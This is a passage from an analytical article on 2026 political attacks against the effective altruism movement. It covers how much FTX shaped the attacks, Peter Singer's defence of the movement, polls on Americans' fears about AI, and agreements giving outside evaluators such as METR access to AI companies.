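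The article also describes a plan to buy the Pacific island of Nauru and build a bunker there, from which a few effective altruists could repopulate the world after a catastrophe. It presents the plan as Bankman-Fried's idea, but the FTX estate, which made the plan public in a lawsuit, attributed it to a memo between his brother Gabriel and an officer of the FTX Foundation.

The New Republic writer concedes that many effective altruists fund worthwhile projects, but argues more broadly that no formula can settle how much one person's good counts against another's. A funder of cancer research would choose different diseases depending on whether it counted lives saved or years of life gained. Someone has to make that choice, and in practice it is often a billionaire. This worry would be reasonable even if FTX had never existed, but FTX makes it easier to illustrate.

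Futrelle attacks both sides. He treats Sacks's theory as a conspiracy theory and attributes Trump's anger to concern for the stock market, but he also considers the movement's excesses far worse than its warnings about AI. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company also told Curi and Caputo that what effective altruists believe is "crazy" and "dangerous". Like Sacks, the donor has an interest in light regulation.

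### Is FTX the cause or just useful material?

One test is to remove Bankman-Fried from each accusation and see how much is left.

| Accusation | Main basis | Part played by FTX |
|---|---|---|
| Fellows give a billionaire's foundation too much influence | Conflict of interest | Made people more suspicious |
| Effective altruists on OpenAI's board acted out of fear | Ideology | A comparison |
| Anthropic spreads fear to hurt its competitors | Opposition to regulation | None |
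| Anthropic lectures the military | Ideology and a contract dispute | None |
| The movement puts foreigners and shrimp before Americans | Ideology | A mention in the memo |
| METR cannot judge Anthropic fairly | Conflict of interest | A comparison and a returned grant |
| The movement excuses the greed of the rich | Ideology and the fraud | The main example |

Only the last accusation would lose much. The timing fits this too. The administration's attacks followed Anthropic's refusal in February and Amodei's essay in September, not the appeals court's ruling against Bankman-Fried in June. Officials also made little or nothing of his petition to the Supreme Court, which he filed two days before the essay, though both the ruling and the petition gave them reasons to talk about FTX in 2026.

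FTX may still have contributed in a way this test would not detect. Before November 2022, few people in Washington had strong feelings about effective altruism. Many of them learned the name through the scandal, which gave it an unpleasant association and made it more useful as an insult. The scandal also meant that fewer people were willing to defend the movement by name. Without FTX, the Pentagon might have attacked only "doomers", as it did in another post. That is plausible but impossible to measure. If so, FTX influenced the choice of target more than it caused the anger.

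### Peter Singer's defence

Peter Singer at first took the Pentagon's post for satire. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, he asks how an administration that set up a Department of Government Efficiency can object to effectiveness. He cites GiveWell's estimate that donations of more than $2.6 billion to the charities it recommends will save over 340,000 lives. The adviser who wrote the memo had targeted Singer, calling him effective altruism's philosophical authority and bringing up his most controversial opinions on other subjects. Singer replies that the adviser exaggerates his importance and that nobody has shown those opinions influenced the movement.

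His best argument is that AI is only one of the movement's concerns. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, 61% of answers to a question about resources favoured people and animals suffering now, and 35% favoured long-term causes, which then included AI safety. Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, similarly told AFP in November that global health and development has received much more of the movement's money than AI for many years, although AI now gets the most emphasis.

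Singer also says he has never been an "AI doomer" and has often criticised other effective altruists for focusing too much on extinction. But he thinks controlling AI is no longer a matter for the distant future, and he fears that turning it into a party issue, as happened with climate change, will make international cooperation impossible.

Singer's article is a good answer to the claim that effective altruism is a front for fear of AI. It does not help METR, because a movement can do excellent work on malaria and still fund an evaluator too closely tied to the company it evaluates. Singer does not mention FTX. That makes sense in a reply to officials who hardly brought it up, but it means the article does not address doubts about the movement that come from Bankman-Fried.

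### Did the attacks change what the public thinks about AI?

Politico published a poll in mid-September in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The research company Public First had put the questions to 2,064 adults online. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Answer | All | Trump voters | Harris voters |
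|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Significant risk | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| Moderate risk | 26% | 27% | 29% |
| Pause development to reduce the risks | 48% | 44% | 58% |
| Continue development | 31% | 40% | 28% |

About six in ten of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk in something he was calling a hoax, and slightly more of them wanted a pause in development than wanted it to continue. Roughly half of those polled thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% considered the warnings a marketing strategy, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. Sacks's suspicion of the companies' motives was evidently a minority view.

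Forlini suggests that fear of AI has grown since the administration began its campaign, and cites this poll. The poll cannot support that conclusion, because Public First asked its questions from 13 to 15 September and Trump's attacks began on the 14th, so many people had probably answered before they could have heard of the attacks. It better reflects opinion at the start of the campaign. Politico's summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, also overstates the result by dropping the word "moderate".

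Later polls show no sign that the attacks worked. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival and 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies. Those questions differ from Politico's, so the higher figure is not evidence of a rise. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI's development but not stop it. In March, an Ipsos poll that Singer cites had already found that 66% favoured slowing down.

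Pollsters were measuring opinions about AI, and most Americans had never heard of effective altruism. A campaign could therefore ruin the movement's reputation without making the public less worried about AI.

### Contracts, evaluators and bills

Few decisions seem to have depended on the association with effective altruism, and none on FTX. Hegseth's action against Anthropic came closest. But on 29 September, two weeks after the Pentagon's post, Trump signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety with six companies, including Anthropic. The companies agreed to outside evaluations, roughly what Amodei had asked for.

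METR gained work after the controversy. Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which cites a TechCrunch report. METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customers' data, and METR can tell the public if it thinks a removal was unjustified. These terms answer some of the concern about independence, because they make it harder for a friendly evaluator to hide a bad result or for a hostile company to suppress one.

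OpenAI also chose METR, though it has less reason than Anthropic to trust METR's friends. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR and three other testers, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the four testers good choices but complains that OpenAI is giving them less access than Sam Altman had promised.

Opponents of California's 2024 AI bill emphasized the Center for AI Safety's role in it and the center's effective altruist funders. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, he objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. In 2026, the argument over a draft federal bill leaked from Anthropic was largely about how much state law it would override, and some of its sharpest critics wanted stricter AI rules.

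The association may do more harm where AI safety groups look for conservative allies. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that Humans First, a campaign aimed at Trump's supporters, grew out of a project the Center for AI Safety set up with early funding from Open Philanthropy. The activist Amy Kremer told the Examiner that the idea was great in theory but "just wasn't going to work", because the left and the right operate so differently. The article traces money from Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, rather than from FTX, which had also funded the center.
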